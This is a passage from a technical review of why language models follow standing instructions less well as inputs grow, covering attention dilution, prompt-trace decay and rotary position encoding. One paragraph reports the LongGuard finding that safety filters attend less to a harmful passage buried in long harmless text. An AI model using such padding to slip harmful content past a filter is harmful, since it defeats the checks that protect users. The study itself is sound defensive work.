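| Gemini 1.5 Pro, name the person described | 100.0 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, describe the named person | 97.2 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, name the person described | 100.0 | 94.0 | 89.5 | 91.0 |

Of the three models in the table, only GPT-4 declines steadily, although Wang and colleagues say that all models follow a downward trend. GPT-4o-mini loses a little at the first gap and then levels off. On one type of question, Gemini 1.5 Pro loses 36 points at 1,000 tokens and recovers 14 of them by 3,000.

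The same amount of filler did much less harm when it came before the names, after the descriptions, or both. Filler after the descriptions lies between the facts and the question, so distance from the question mattered less than the gap between the facts. This may be because a model can connect a name and a description while reading them if they are close together, then use the result later. The French instruction has no related text nearby, so the model can connect it with the question about London only after reading the whole report.

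Firooz, Sanjabi and colleagues (2024), in *Lost-in-Distance*, found a similar effect over much shorter gaps. They gave models separate lists of the connections of two points in a network and asked how many connections the points shared. The prompts averaged only about 660 to 1,260 tokens. GPT-4 did best when the shared connections came at the end of the first list and the start of the second, which put them close together but in the middle of the prompt.

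To separate the effect of the gap from that of position, Firooz and colleagues fitted this formula:

$$F(p_1,p_2)=\gamma\,G(p_1)\,G(p_2)\,H(|p_2-p_1|)$$

$F$ is accuracy on the joint task when the relevant facts are at positions $p_1$ and $p_2$. $G$ is accuracy at looking up a single fact at a given position, $\gamma$ is a scaling constant, and $H$ is the effect of the gap. On data not used to fit the formula, including $H$ reduced the typical prediction error from 27.1 to 14.5 percentage points for one way of writing out the network, and from 22.4 to 13.6 and from 26.7 to 17.4 for two others. After allowing for position, accuracy was up to three times as high at small gaps as at large ones.

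Ten related facts can be spread out as well as two. In the benchmark LongPiBench, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, hid ten relevant items in inputs of 32,000 tokens. They increased the spacing in 16 steps. With $L$ tokens of input, the distance between neighbouring items at step $l$ is

$$\text{distance}=\frac{L}{10-1}\times\frac{l-1}{16-1}$$

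The items are adjacent at step 1, about 240 tokens apart at step 2, and about 3,600 tokens apart at step 16. One task was to list every table row that matched a given country. The scores below are the percentages of matching rows that the models found.

| Model | Rows adjacent | About 240 tokens apart | About 3,600 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
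| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100.0 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 |

Most of the loss came with the first gap, and making the gap 15 times larger usually added little. If distance were the main problem, scores should have kept falling. It seems more likely that adjacent rows are especially easy, because a model that finds one can keep copying. Tian and colleagues say they cannot explain the pattern.

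A broader statistical comparison in *Beyond Context Length* (2026) also found a benefit from keeping facts together. Performance on the same task fell by about 1.1 points from a fairly short to a fairly long input when the evidence was concentrated, and by 2.0 points when it was dispersed. Both drops are small compared with the losses in the artificial tests.

### Position and the size of the window

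The remaining complication is position. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported the U-shaped curve described earlier, with accuracy highest at the two ends of the input. Models at that time had small context windows, and the curve did not always appear in later tests on longer inputs.

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They measured input length as a share of each model's context window:

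$$L_{\text{rel}}=\frac{L_{\text{input}}}{L_{\text{max}}}$$

One study tested six open models with context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The relevant text came first, in the middle or last, and the input filled between 6% and 100% of the window. Up to about half the window, accuracy followed the U-shaped curve, with better results for text at the beginning and end than in the middle. Beyond that, accuracy for text at the beginning dropped to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for text at the end held up. When Llama-3-70B's window was full, it answered reasoning questions best with the relevant text at the end and worst with it at the beginning, as expected if accuracy simply fell with distance.

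*HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, also found that models generally did best with the most recent text and, in long inputs, often recalled facts from the middle better than facts from the start. System prompts always come first, so they may benefit from their position in a short conversation and lose that benefit as the context window fills up.

In the running example, the report takes up only 2% of a million-token window. If the findings of Veseli and colleagues carry over, the instruction should still benefit from being first. But the largest window they tested was 128,000 tokens, and the effect may depend on the lengths that were common in a model's training rather than on its advertised limit.

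Each problem in these tests came with a reasoning question and a simpler question about one of the facts needed to answer it. Qwen2.5-32B answered 82% of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the simpler question right, and 38% when it got the simpler question wrong. Once a model had retrieved the fact, the fact's position made much less difference to the reasoning, and for some models almost none.

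This result is compatible with models failing despite perfect recitation. Veseli and colleagues compared positions within inputs of the same length, so their comparison would not show whether a longer input harms reasoning equally at every position. Their retrieval check was also much weaker than recitation, because it was a true-or-false question that a model could get right half the time by guessing.

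Position mattered less in some stronger models. When Tian and colleagues moved all ten table rows together through the input, GPT-4o-mini found at least 96% of them at every position. Qwen2.5-7B found as few as 45% when the rows were a little past the middle, while Qwen2.5-14B always found at least 80%.

They also moved the request itself. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B did much worse when the request came only after the table than when it came only before it, the opposite of what we would expect if only distance mattered. This supports the earlier suggestion that a request at the start can influence how a model represents the text that follows. If the same applies to standing instructions, moving the French instruction to the end would remove the distance but also this advantage.

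Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) popularised the idea that models become less reliable as their input grows. Chroma sells software for retrieving relevant passages, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on tasks that stayed the same as the input grew. Performance fell with length in every experiment, and fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the hidden sentence that answered it. Adding one misleading sentence reduced accuracy, and adding four reduced it further. But Chroma found no notable difference between 11 positions of the hidden sentence, so these results show an effect of length but little sign of an effect of distance.

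### Recall in the models of 2026

The best models of 2026 can find text at far greater distances. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must reproduce the response to a particular one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million, according to Simon Willison's weblog (September 2026). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists GPT-6.2 Astra as that model's replacement.

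Such a test tells the model at the end what to look for, which the question about London does not.

Claude Mythos 5 does less well when it has to combine what it finds. GraphWalks, another long-input test, gives the model a large network and asks it to trace connections. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, quotes the scores from Anthropic's system card for the model (2026). On a search that spreads outwards from one point through several steps, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Chroma points out that the network grows with the input, so the longer search is also harder. Comparing two tasks at the same length avoids that problem. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 when it only had to find the points linked directly to a given one, 18 points more than on the search through several steps.

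## How attention to an instruction thins out as text accumulates

Even if a model can find any passage on request, a standing instruction shares the model's attention with all the other text in the input. Dilution is the simplest explanation of why this should weaken the instruction's effect. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of dilution in detail, but it is less clear how much of the decline in instruction following it explains in real models.

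### The margin an instruction needs

Suppose a system prompt of 200 tokens precedes 20,000 tokens of other text. If a head scores all tokens alike, the system prompt gets 200 of 20,200 equal shares, or about 1% of the attention. To get more, its tokens must score higher than the rest. With $P$ tokens of instructions, $N$ other tokens and a margin of $m$ between their scores, the instructions receive

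$$\text{share}=\frac{Pe^{m}}{Pe^{m}+N}$$

This is half when $Pe^{m}=N$, so the margin must be $\ln(N/P)=\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The table shows what happens to the same 200 tokens as the other text grows.

| Other tokens | Share with equal scores | Share with a margin of 4.6 | Margin needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9% | 91% | 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 50% | 4.6 |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 6.9 |
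| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 2% | 8.5 |

Each tenfold increase in the text adds 2.3 to the margin needed, so a fixed margin eventually falls short. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove more generally that guaranteeing a fixed share of attention in the worst case requires a margin that grows with the logarithm of the input length. *LaPA²* (2025) shows that if all scores come from the same distribution, the share of attention on a fixed opening passage falls in inverse proportion to the total length, including the text the model has written.

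A model can't increase its margins without limit. Most transformers rescale each hidden state to a standard length before computing queries and keys, so the model's weights limit how large the scores can get. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that when scores are bounded in this way, every token's attention weight must eventually shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens.

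But the ceiling may be high enough not to matter at the lengths people use. Xiang found that the typical gap between a head's highest and lowest scores was 17 to 18 in the early layers of a small trained model and exceeded 69 in deep layers. A margin of 8.5 would hold half of the attention against a million tokens. The measured gaps show that trained heads can produce such a margin, but not that instructions receive one.

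Dilution comes from the softmax function rather than from attention in general, because softmax gives every token some weight, however low its score. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses an alternative that gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens scoring far enough below the best ones. The required gap in scores does not depend on the length of the text, provided the number of high-scoring tokens stays the same.

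### Which tokens compete

The formula treats all other tokens alike, but a few tokens from text that resembles the target can take more attention than thousands of ordinary ones. *The First Drop of Ink* measured scores in the attention heads most responsible for retrieval. One token from a passage that closely resembled the target had as much weight as about 340 tokens from an easily dismissed passage. At that ratio, if a tenth of the distracting text closely resembles the target, that tenth takes about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors. This could explain why accuracy collapsed so early in the same experiments.

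Longer text also makes it more likely that some irrelevant token will score highly by chance. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* models this case and concludes that the margin must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln N}$, where $N$ counts only the tokens that effectively compete, which may be far fewer than the tokens in the input. This minimum is compatible with the logarithmic rule.

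Other theoretical work estimates the factor $\beta$ by which a model would have to multiply all its scores, as the text grows, to keep its attention selective. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) take a simplified case in which each token matches itself best and all other tokens equally well. If the others score lower by a gap $g$, multiplying by $\beta$ reduces each one's weight to $e^{-\beta g}$ times that of the best match. Together, $n$ of them have $ne^{-\beta g}$ times its weight, so the best match outweighs them only if $\beta$ exceeds $(\ln n)/g$. Attention flattens towards a plain average of the text below this threshold, while above it each token attends almost only to itself.

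Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, instead assume that the keys point in random directions. Under that assumption, the nearest competing keys get closer to the query as the text grows, so the factor has to grow as a power of $n$. Bruno and colleagues see no real conflict between the growth laws, because each follows from a different assumption about the competing scores.

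Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, make this precise by counting competitors. If $N_n(g)$ is the number of tokens that score within $g$ of the highest score, the critical factor is

$$\Lambda_n=\max_{g>0}\frac{\ln N_n(g)}{g}$$

Many tokens close to the top make $\Lambda_n$ large, while tokens far below the top hardly affect it. Tests on real models gave no single growth law. On texts longer than those in its training, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted words best when the factor grew roughly as $(\ln n)^2$ to $(\ln n)^{2.5}$. When Hayase and Karakida let a small GPT model learn its own factors, they grew only as about $(\ln n)^{0.4}$ to $(\ln n)^{0.5}$. We therefore can't work out from text length alone how fast an instruction loses attention.

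Training also affects the scores. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on longer sequences concentrated their attention on fewer tokens, however long the test text was. Attention may therefore be diluted by quite different amounts in two models with the same design.

### Attention measured in trained models

Bansal and colleagues measured the share of attention that Qwen3-4B, an open model, gave to the part of a text it had to find. This was a faulty transaction in a bank's log in one task and a faulty line in a program in the other. The table gives the average share over all layers and heads.

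| Task | Input length in tokens | Attention on the target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank log | 512 | 46% | 36% |
| Bank log | 2,536 | 22% | 6% |
| Bank log | 5,120 | 11% | 2.5% |
| Bank log | 9,560 | 4% | 1% |
| Program | 512 | 64% | 50% |
| Program | 2,050 | 38% | 21.6% |
| Program | 7,450 | 26% | 17.2% |
| Program | 10,000 | 12% | 10% |

The dilution formula predicts the end points fairly well. If the target kept the same margin while the number of competitors grew in proportion to the input, its share of attention would fall from 46% to 4.4% in the longest log and from 64% to 8.3% in the longest program. At intermediate lengths, the share falls more slowly than the formula predicts, though an average over many heads need not follow the formula exactly.

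These inputs are a hard case, because every transaction in the log resembles the faulty one. A longer log also gives the model more transactions to check, which could reduce accuracy even without dilution. However, attention and accuracy also rose together when Bansal and colleagues intervened by briefly training the model's queries on the input text. In the longest log, attention on the faulty transaction rose from 4% to 25%, and accuracy rose from 1% to 8.4%. The training may also have helped in other ways.

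In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) kept one relevant fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of background text. The fact received less attention, and the models' predictions of the answer got worse. The fact's tokens also ranked lower by attention weight. Lower-scoring text would have reduced the fact's share of attention but not its rank, so some of the new tokens must have scored higher than the fact's tokens.

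In another experiment, Mudarisov and colleagues let each head use only the tokens it attended to most strongly. As the text grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, the models needed more of these tokens to predict the next words almost as well as with full attention, but those tokens made up a smaller fraction of the text. Attention spreads out as text gets longer, but much less than it would if all scores were equal.

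*LongGuard* (2026) studied safety filters, which are models that judge whether a text is harmful. As harmless text grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the filters paid less attention to the one harmful passage. When the researchers repeated that passage, it received more attention at 32,000 tokens than at 250. Attention therefore depended on the amount of harmful text relative to the surrounding text, rather than on length itself.

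Attention can fall without an immediate loss of accuracy. In the experiments with hidden codes described earlier, Liu tracked the eight heads that attended most to the correct code. In a short input, the code received 51% to 77% of their attention, depending on the model. When many similar statements surrounded it, the share fell to between 17% and 31%. Qwen2.5-1.5B made almost no errors until the share dropped to about 35%, after which its accuracy fell steeply. Neutral text presumably kept the share above this level, which would explain why it reduced accuracy so little even at 32,000 tokens.

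All these tests gave the model something specific to find, but the London question does not. The margin of the French instruction depends on whether training has produced heads that attend to instructions regardless of the question, and none of these experiments measured that.

### A prompt's trace in the hidden states

Xiang measured what remains of an opening prompt when nothing later in the text refers to it. The experiment compares two prompts, for example one that begins "It was raining in Paris today" and one that says it was snowing. Both are followed by the same passage from Wikipedia. At each token of the passage, Xiang subtracted one run's hidden state from the other's:

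$$\Delta_l(t)=h'_l(t)-h_l(t)$$

Here $l$ is the layer and $t$ is the number of tokens since the end of the prompt. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset. Because the later text is identical in both runs, any difference must come from the prompts. To find the part that does not depend on the passage, Xiang averaged the offset over eight passages for each pair of prompts.

The size of the offset falls roughly as a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the rate of decay. If a head attends equally to all tokens, the prompt's share of its attention shrinks with $\alpha = 1$. The table gives the results for two families of small open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and for untrained models with the same architectures but random weights.

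| Model | First layer, untrained | Last layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Last layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not tested | not tested | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, $\alpha$ is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones. At $\alpha=0.6$, the trace shrinks by a factor of $64^{0.6}$, or about 12, between token 16 and token 1,024. At $\alpha=0.36$, it would shrink only about 4.5-fold. A power law also has a long tail, so at $\alpha=0.6$ the trace halves only with each 3.2-fold or so increase in distance.

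The kind of difference between the prompts had surprisingly little effect on how fast its trace faded. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, the trace decayed at a rate of 0.69 when one word was changed and 0.70 when the prompts were two unrelated sentences. It decayed somewhat more slowly when the prompts differed in wording (0.59) or language (0.65). A bigger difference makes the trace larger at the start but does not make it fade more slowly.

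The prompt's cached keys and values stay intact during this decline, so the finding fits the looser reading of the hypothesis, that a complete record can lose its effect. But part of the measured decline comes from the averaging, because in deep layers of trained models the offset points in different directions for different passages and partly cancels out. The offset's actual size decays a little more slowly, at a rate of 0.52 to 0.57 in Pythia-160m.

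These rates may not apply to the French instruction. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the longest measurements ended 2,048 tokens after the prompt, a tenth of the distance in the running example. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the prompts were ordinary sentences. The Wikipedia passages were unrelated to the prompts, so attending to the prompt would do little to help a model predict them. In a preliminary test, though, passages that the models had written from the prompt gave similar rates. Finally, the prompt always came first, so instruction distance and input length grew together.

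### Why the trace must eventually vanish

Xiang also proves that the trace must disappear in the long run. For a prompt of $P$ tokens and a transformer with $L$ layers, the offset in the last layer is at most of the order

$$\frac{P(\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

The proof has three steps. The first puts a limit on dilution. If a head's highest and lowest scores differ by at most $S$, no token can weigh more than $e^{S}$ times as much as any other. The prompt's share of attention is then at most

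$$\frac{Pe^{S}}{P+t}$$

The next step follows the offset through a single layer. Writing $\delta_l(t)$ for its size after layer $l$, Xiang shows that

$$\delta_l(t)\le K_1\,\delta_{l-1}(t)+\frac{K_2}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\delta_{l-1}(j)+\frac{K_3P}{t}$$

The constants $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ depend on the model's weights. The first term is the offset that the token already had. The second is relay, the average offset of the tokens since the prompt, and the third is what the token gets directly from the prompt.

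The last step is to apply this inequality layer by layer. Before the first layer, a token of the shared passage has the same vector in both runs, so its offset is zero and the first layer leaves only the direct term, which shrinks as $P/t$. In the second layer, relay averages $P/j$ over all tokens $j$ up to $t$, which gives about $P(\ln t)/t$. Each further layer adds at most one more factor of $\ln t$. These factors slow the decline, but the $t$ in the denominator eventually outgrows them.

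Two different prompts therefore lead to almost the same next-token probabilities when followed by the same sufficiently long text. The theorem does not rule out many tiny influences adding up over a long output. It assumes that the scores stay bounded and that no hidden state comes too close to zero before the model rescales it. Xiang checked the second condition on sample texts but did not prove it. The proof does not cover recurrent layers or layers that read only a window of recent tokens, so it does not apply to many hybrid models.

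For trained models, the bound is too loose to matter at any length Xiang measured, because the factor $e^{S}$ is so large. With a spread $S$ of 17, it is about 24 million, so for a prompt of 28 tokens the first step limits the share of attention to less than 100% only after nearly 700 million tokens. In an untrained model the spread is about 2, and the limit starts to matter after fewer than 200 tokens. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the rates measured in trained models.

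Untrained models are easier to explain. Xiang exactly solved a simplified model in which every head attends equally to all tokens and each layer passes on the offset with a fixed strength. The offset in this model shrinks as slowly as the bound allows, so the logarithms in the bound are not an artefact of the proof. Once its strengths were fitted, the model closely reproduced the curves of untrained Pythia-1b, but it did not match the first layers of untrained Qwen.

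### Direct attention and relay

To see how the prompt's influence reaches later tokens, Xiang split what each attention layer adds to the offset into two parts. The direct part comes from attention to the prompt, and the relay part comes from attention to the tokens after it. The table shows how the deepest layer Xiang measured in Pythia-160m changes over training. The last column gives the relay part's share of the squared offset about 1,000 tokens after the prompt.

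| Training step | Decay of the whole offset | Decay of the direct part | Decay of relay | Share from relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 512 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 88% |
| 143,000 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 53% |

Before training, relay accounts for nearly all of the remaining trace and hardly decays, because each token averages everything before it and so keeps passing on information from the prompt. Relay starts to lose this information early in training. Between steps 128 and 512, or roughly 0.3 to 1 billion training tokens, the decay rate in this layer rose from 0.41 to 0.68, and attention in the deeper layers became much more selective.

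At the end of training, each part decays more slowly than their sum because the two point in partly opposite directions and increasingly cancel as the distance grows. Xiang therefore considers only the sum reliable at that stage.

The architecture produces the decay even before a model can learn from human writing to neglect distant words. In an untrained model, the trace also fades as a power law, and at the same rate when Xiang shuffles the sentences of the passage. Training made the decay considerably faster in the deeper layers. In those layers of trained models, the trace faded more slowly when the sentences were shuffled. Xiang suggests that coherent text offers more relevant recent material, which displaces the prompt, but did not test this.

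Relay may also be why a request placed at the start sometimes worked better than one at the end. Text on either side of a request takes attention away from it, but only text that comes after the request can also relay it.

Bansal and colleagues prove a limit on relay through the text a model writes while reasoning. In a single layer, a new token can take no more of the target's signal directly than the share of its attention that goes to the target. If dilution has made that share tiny, writing more tokens does not restore the signal. Their result does not rule out that other tokens already carry the information from earlier layers, as in Xiang's relay.

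Attention weights can therefore be a misleading measure of how much an instruction still matters. Early in training, they don't capture any information relayed through other tokens. Later, many heads put much of their attention on the first token or on punctuation in the prompt. These tokens, called attention sinks, carry little information about the prompt. In Pythia-160m, attention weights predicted the decay of the trace only around steps 512 to 1,000. Sinks can't have started the forgetting in this model, because the first token received at most 0.3% of attention until step 1,000, when the faster decay was already in place.

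Liu found attention weights more useful, but chose the eight heads that attended most to the code. In addition, the task was to retrieve a fact, which may depend more on direct attention than on relay.

### Boosting the prompt

If dilution causes the forgetting, cancelling it should stop the decay. Xiang tested this by adding a bonus to the scores of the prompt's tokens, which for a token at position $q$ in the input was

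$$s\,\ln\frac{q+1}{P}$$

At full strength ($s=1$), this is almost exactly the margin from the first table. If the scores were otherwise equal, it would keep the prompt's share at about half, no matter how long the text became.

In the last measured layer of Pythia-160m, the full bonus reduced the decay rate from 0.35 to 0.06 in the untrained model and from 0.65 to 0.25 in the trained one. Xiang then fitted a separate bonus for each head to keep that head's attention to the prompt from declining. In the trained model, this brought the rate below zero in every layer reported (−0.01 in the last measured layer), so the prompt's influence grew slightly with distance.

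Such a strong intervention might damage the model. As a control, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch at the beginning of the Wikipedia passage. The table compares the two interventions in the trained model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so higher is worse.

| Strength of the bonus | Decay rate, prompt boosted | Change in perplexity | Decay rate, placebo | Change in perplexity |
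|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the decay much more than the placebo did. The placebo also had some effect, probably because the tokens right after the prompt contain some information from it. The separate bonuses for each head were far more damaging and raised perplexity by at least 140%, so the behavior of a model with those bonuses is weak evidence of how the normal model works.

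Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting in these models and that no second mechanism is needed. The test supports a slightly weaker claim, that the trace fades because attention to the prompt falls. Attention may fall because more tokens compete for it, or because the model has learned to give distant tokens lower scores. A bonus that grows with distance would cancel either effect. If competition between equal scores were the only cause, the full bonus should have removed the decay, but some remained in the trained model.

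### What survives in the text

When a model writes a continuation, the prompt can also influence later words through the text the model has already written. Xiang had small Pythia and Qwen models continue different versions of three scenes, 32 times for each version, then used a simple classifier to predict which version the model had started from based on the words in a short stretch of output.

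By 512 tokens, a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre in the prompt was no longer detectable from the output. The prompt's language still was, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing. But when both prompts were followed by the same text, the trace of their language in the hidden states faded almost as fast as that of a single changed word. The language therefore seems to have remained detectable in the output because the model kept continuing text already written in that language.

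This route was not entirely reliable. In each scene, between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 outputs switched language, mostly to Chinese.

For the French instruction, the same effect at first makes an English answer more likely, because the report and the question are both in English. The instruction has to outweigh this when the model writes its first words. The text starts to favour French only once the answer has begun in French.

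## How position encoding and training limit a model's reach

Position encoding and limited training can lower an instruction's share of attention, as can competition from other tokens. The position encoding helps determine the attention score between two tokens, so the score changes as they move apart. The model may also have been trained little on large distances.

### Rotary position encoding

Llama, Gemma, Qwen and many other models use rotary position encoding (RoPE). Each attention head computes its queries and keys, then splits each vector into pairs of numbers, which we can draw as arrows in a plane. Before the head compares a query with a key, RoPE rotates every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position.

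Take a single pair that turns by 10° per token, and suppose the query and the key both start as the arrow (1, 0). A key at position 4 turns by 40° and becomes (0.766, 0.643). A query at position 7 turns by 70° and becomes (0.342, 0.940). Their dot product is

$$0.766\times0.342+0.643\times0.940\approx0.87$$

This is the cosine of 30°, the angle between the arrows. If we put 100 more tokens in front of both, the key turns by 1,040° and the query by 1,070°. The angle between them is still 30°, so the score is still 0.87. The score therefore depends on the distance between the tokens, not on their absolute positions. At a distance of 9 tokens the angle is 90° and the score is 0, at 18 the angle is 180° and the score is −1, and at 36 the angle is a full turn and the score is back to 1.

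A real head adds up many such pairs. For a query and a key that are $m$ tokens apart, and leaving out the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score is

$$S(m)=\sum_{n=0}^{h-1}|q_n|\,|k_n|\cos(\phi_n+m\,\omega_n),\qquad \omega_n=B^{-n/h}$$

Here $h$ is the number of pairs, $|q_n|$ and $|k_n|$ are the lengths of the arrows in pair $n$, and $\phi_n$ is the angle between them before rotation. The lengths and the angle depend on what the tokens are. A constant $B$, called the base, fixes the speed $\omega_n$, in radians per token, in advance.

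The pairs rotate at very different speeds. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a head with 64 pairs and a base of 500,000, as in Llama 3. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes more than 5,200 full turns and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. Over the 20,000 tokens of the running example, the fastest makes about 3,180 turns and the slowest rotates by less than 3°.

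A key's rotation depends only on its own position, so the cached key for "French" can still stay the same, and only the query's rotation has to change.

### Does the score fall with distance?

The developers of rotary encoding argued in its favour that scores decay as tokens move apart, and many later papers repeat this. The result they proved is weaker. *CoCA* (2023) restates it as an inequality:

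$$|S(m)|\le\Big(\max_n|c_{n+1}-c_n|\Big)\sum_{j=1}^{h}|A_j(m)|,\qquad A_j(m)=\sum_{n=0}^{j-1}e^{im\omega_n}$$

The complex number $c_n$ combines the lengths and the starting angle of pair $n$, and $A_j(m)$ adds up the first $j$ rotations as points on a circle. At distance zero these points coincide and the sum is large. At larger distances they point in different directions and partly cancel, so the right-hand side tends to fall. *CoCA* concludes that the score falls too, but the inequality gives only an upper bound, so a score well below the bound can rise while the bound falls.

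Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that for any query and any distance, there is a key that gets the most attention at exactly that distance, so attention need not decay with distance. In the example with one pair, a key that starts 90° ahead of the query scores 0 at distance zero and 1 at a distance of nine tokens. They also proved that if the entries of queries and keys are independent normal random numbers, the expected score is zero at every distance. Decay appears when every entry of both vectors is the same, but trained models don't produce such vectors.

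A different kind of decay has better support. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) showed that a head becomes less able to favour similar tokens over random ones as distance grows. The formula for $S(m)$ explains why. When a key matches a query, the starting angles are near zero, so every pair adds to the score at first. At long distances, the fast pairs contribute a mix of positive and negative amounts, and only the slow pairs still favour the match. With the original base of 10,000, none of the 64 pairs stays within one radian of its starting angle over 20,000 tokens. With a base of 500,000, 15 of them do.

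Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) show in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that raising RoPE's base helps a head tell tokens apart but makes it worse at telling positions apart, and that no base preserves both abilities in long contexts. In their experiments, many heads and layers did not overcome the problem.

Wu, Du and Peng work out this trade-off for a single head. They define a semantic reversal as a case where a head scores one key above another at close range but below it at some other distance, although neither token has changed. The fast pairs cause these reversals because their total, over many distances, behaves roughly like normally distributed noise around zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the slow pairs give "French" a lead of 2 over some ordinary word, the order reverses at about 2% of distances. With a lead of 1,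 it reverses at about 16%.

Weakening the fast pairs would prevent reversals, but the head needs them to distinguish neighbouring positions. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, a head cannot maintain a given lead against both problems beyond some context length. The proof concerns one comparison in one head, so it does not set a maximum length for a whole model.

Reversal seems the more serious problem for the French instruction, since a head can use the instruction without distinguishing a distance of 20,000 tokens from one of 20,001. But reversals occur at some distances and not others, so they would make a head unreliable at long range rather than steadily weaker.

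Wu, Du and Peng also tested the theory by rescaling the fast pairs in models that were already trained. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the best results among many tasks and settings, so typical gains must be smaller. The gains still show that some failures come from the position encoding, because the text and trained weights stayed the same.

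### Which rotations a model learns to use

An untrained model uses all the pairs almost equally. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) measured how much each pair contributes to the scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that training concentrates the contributions in a limited range of slow pairs. The pattern was similar for general instructions and mathematics problems, so it comes from the trained weights rather than the prompt.

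They explain the pattern by the distances that matter in the training data. A pair with speed $\theta$ can put distances in order only up to half a turn, or $\pi/\theta$ tokens, because beyond that its arrow starts to come back. Within this range, a faster pair separates positions more clearly. If all the relevant text lies within $W$ tokens, the best choice is therefore the fastest pair that makes no more than half a turn over that distance:

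$$\theta^{*}=\frac{\pi}{W}$$

This gives about 0.2 radians per token when everything relevant is within 16 tokens, and about 0.00016 when it extends over 20,000.

To test the prediction, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie trained a small two-layer model on sequences of 4,096 noisy numbers, divided into blocks. The numbers within each block shared an underlying value. The model always had to reproduce the number 16 places back, while block length varied between experiments from 32 to 2,048. Longer blocks made more distant numbers informative. The model's average rotation speed fell as the blocks grew, and the best fit was 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted $\pi$.

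Only the data changed in this experiment, so training can determine how far a position encoding reaches in practice. Human language has structure at many scales, from neighbouring words to whole documents, and the theorem does not predict one best speed for it.

### Distances that training neglects

Even long training texts contain few examples of large distances. A sequence of $N$ tokens contains $N-d$ pairs of tokens that are exactly $d$ apart. A sequence of 2,048 tokens therefore has 2,047 pairs of neighbours, 1,024 pairs at a distance of 1,024, and one pair at a distance of 2,047. About a quarter of all pairs are more than half the sequence apart, and about 6% are more than three-quarters apart.

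Real documents make the imbalance worse because many are short. For a collection of texts $C$, the number of pairs at distance $d$ is

$$f(d)=\sum_{s\in C}\max(|s|-d,\,0)$$

where $|s|$ is the length of text $s$. A text of 8,000 tokens contributes nothing at all at a distance of 20,000. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, counted the pairs in SlimPajama, a large public training collection, after cutting it into sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. Fewer than 20% were at least 1,024 tokens apart and fewer than 5% at least 1,536.

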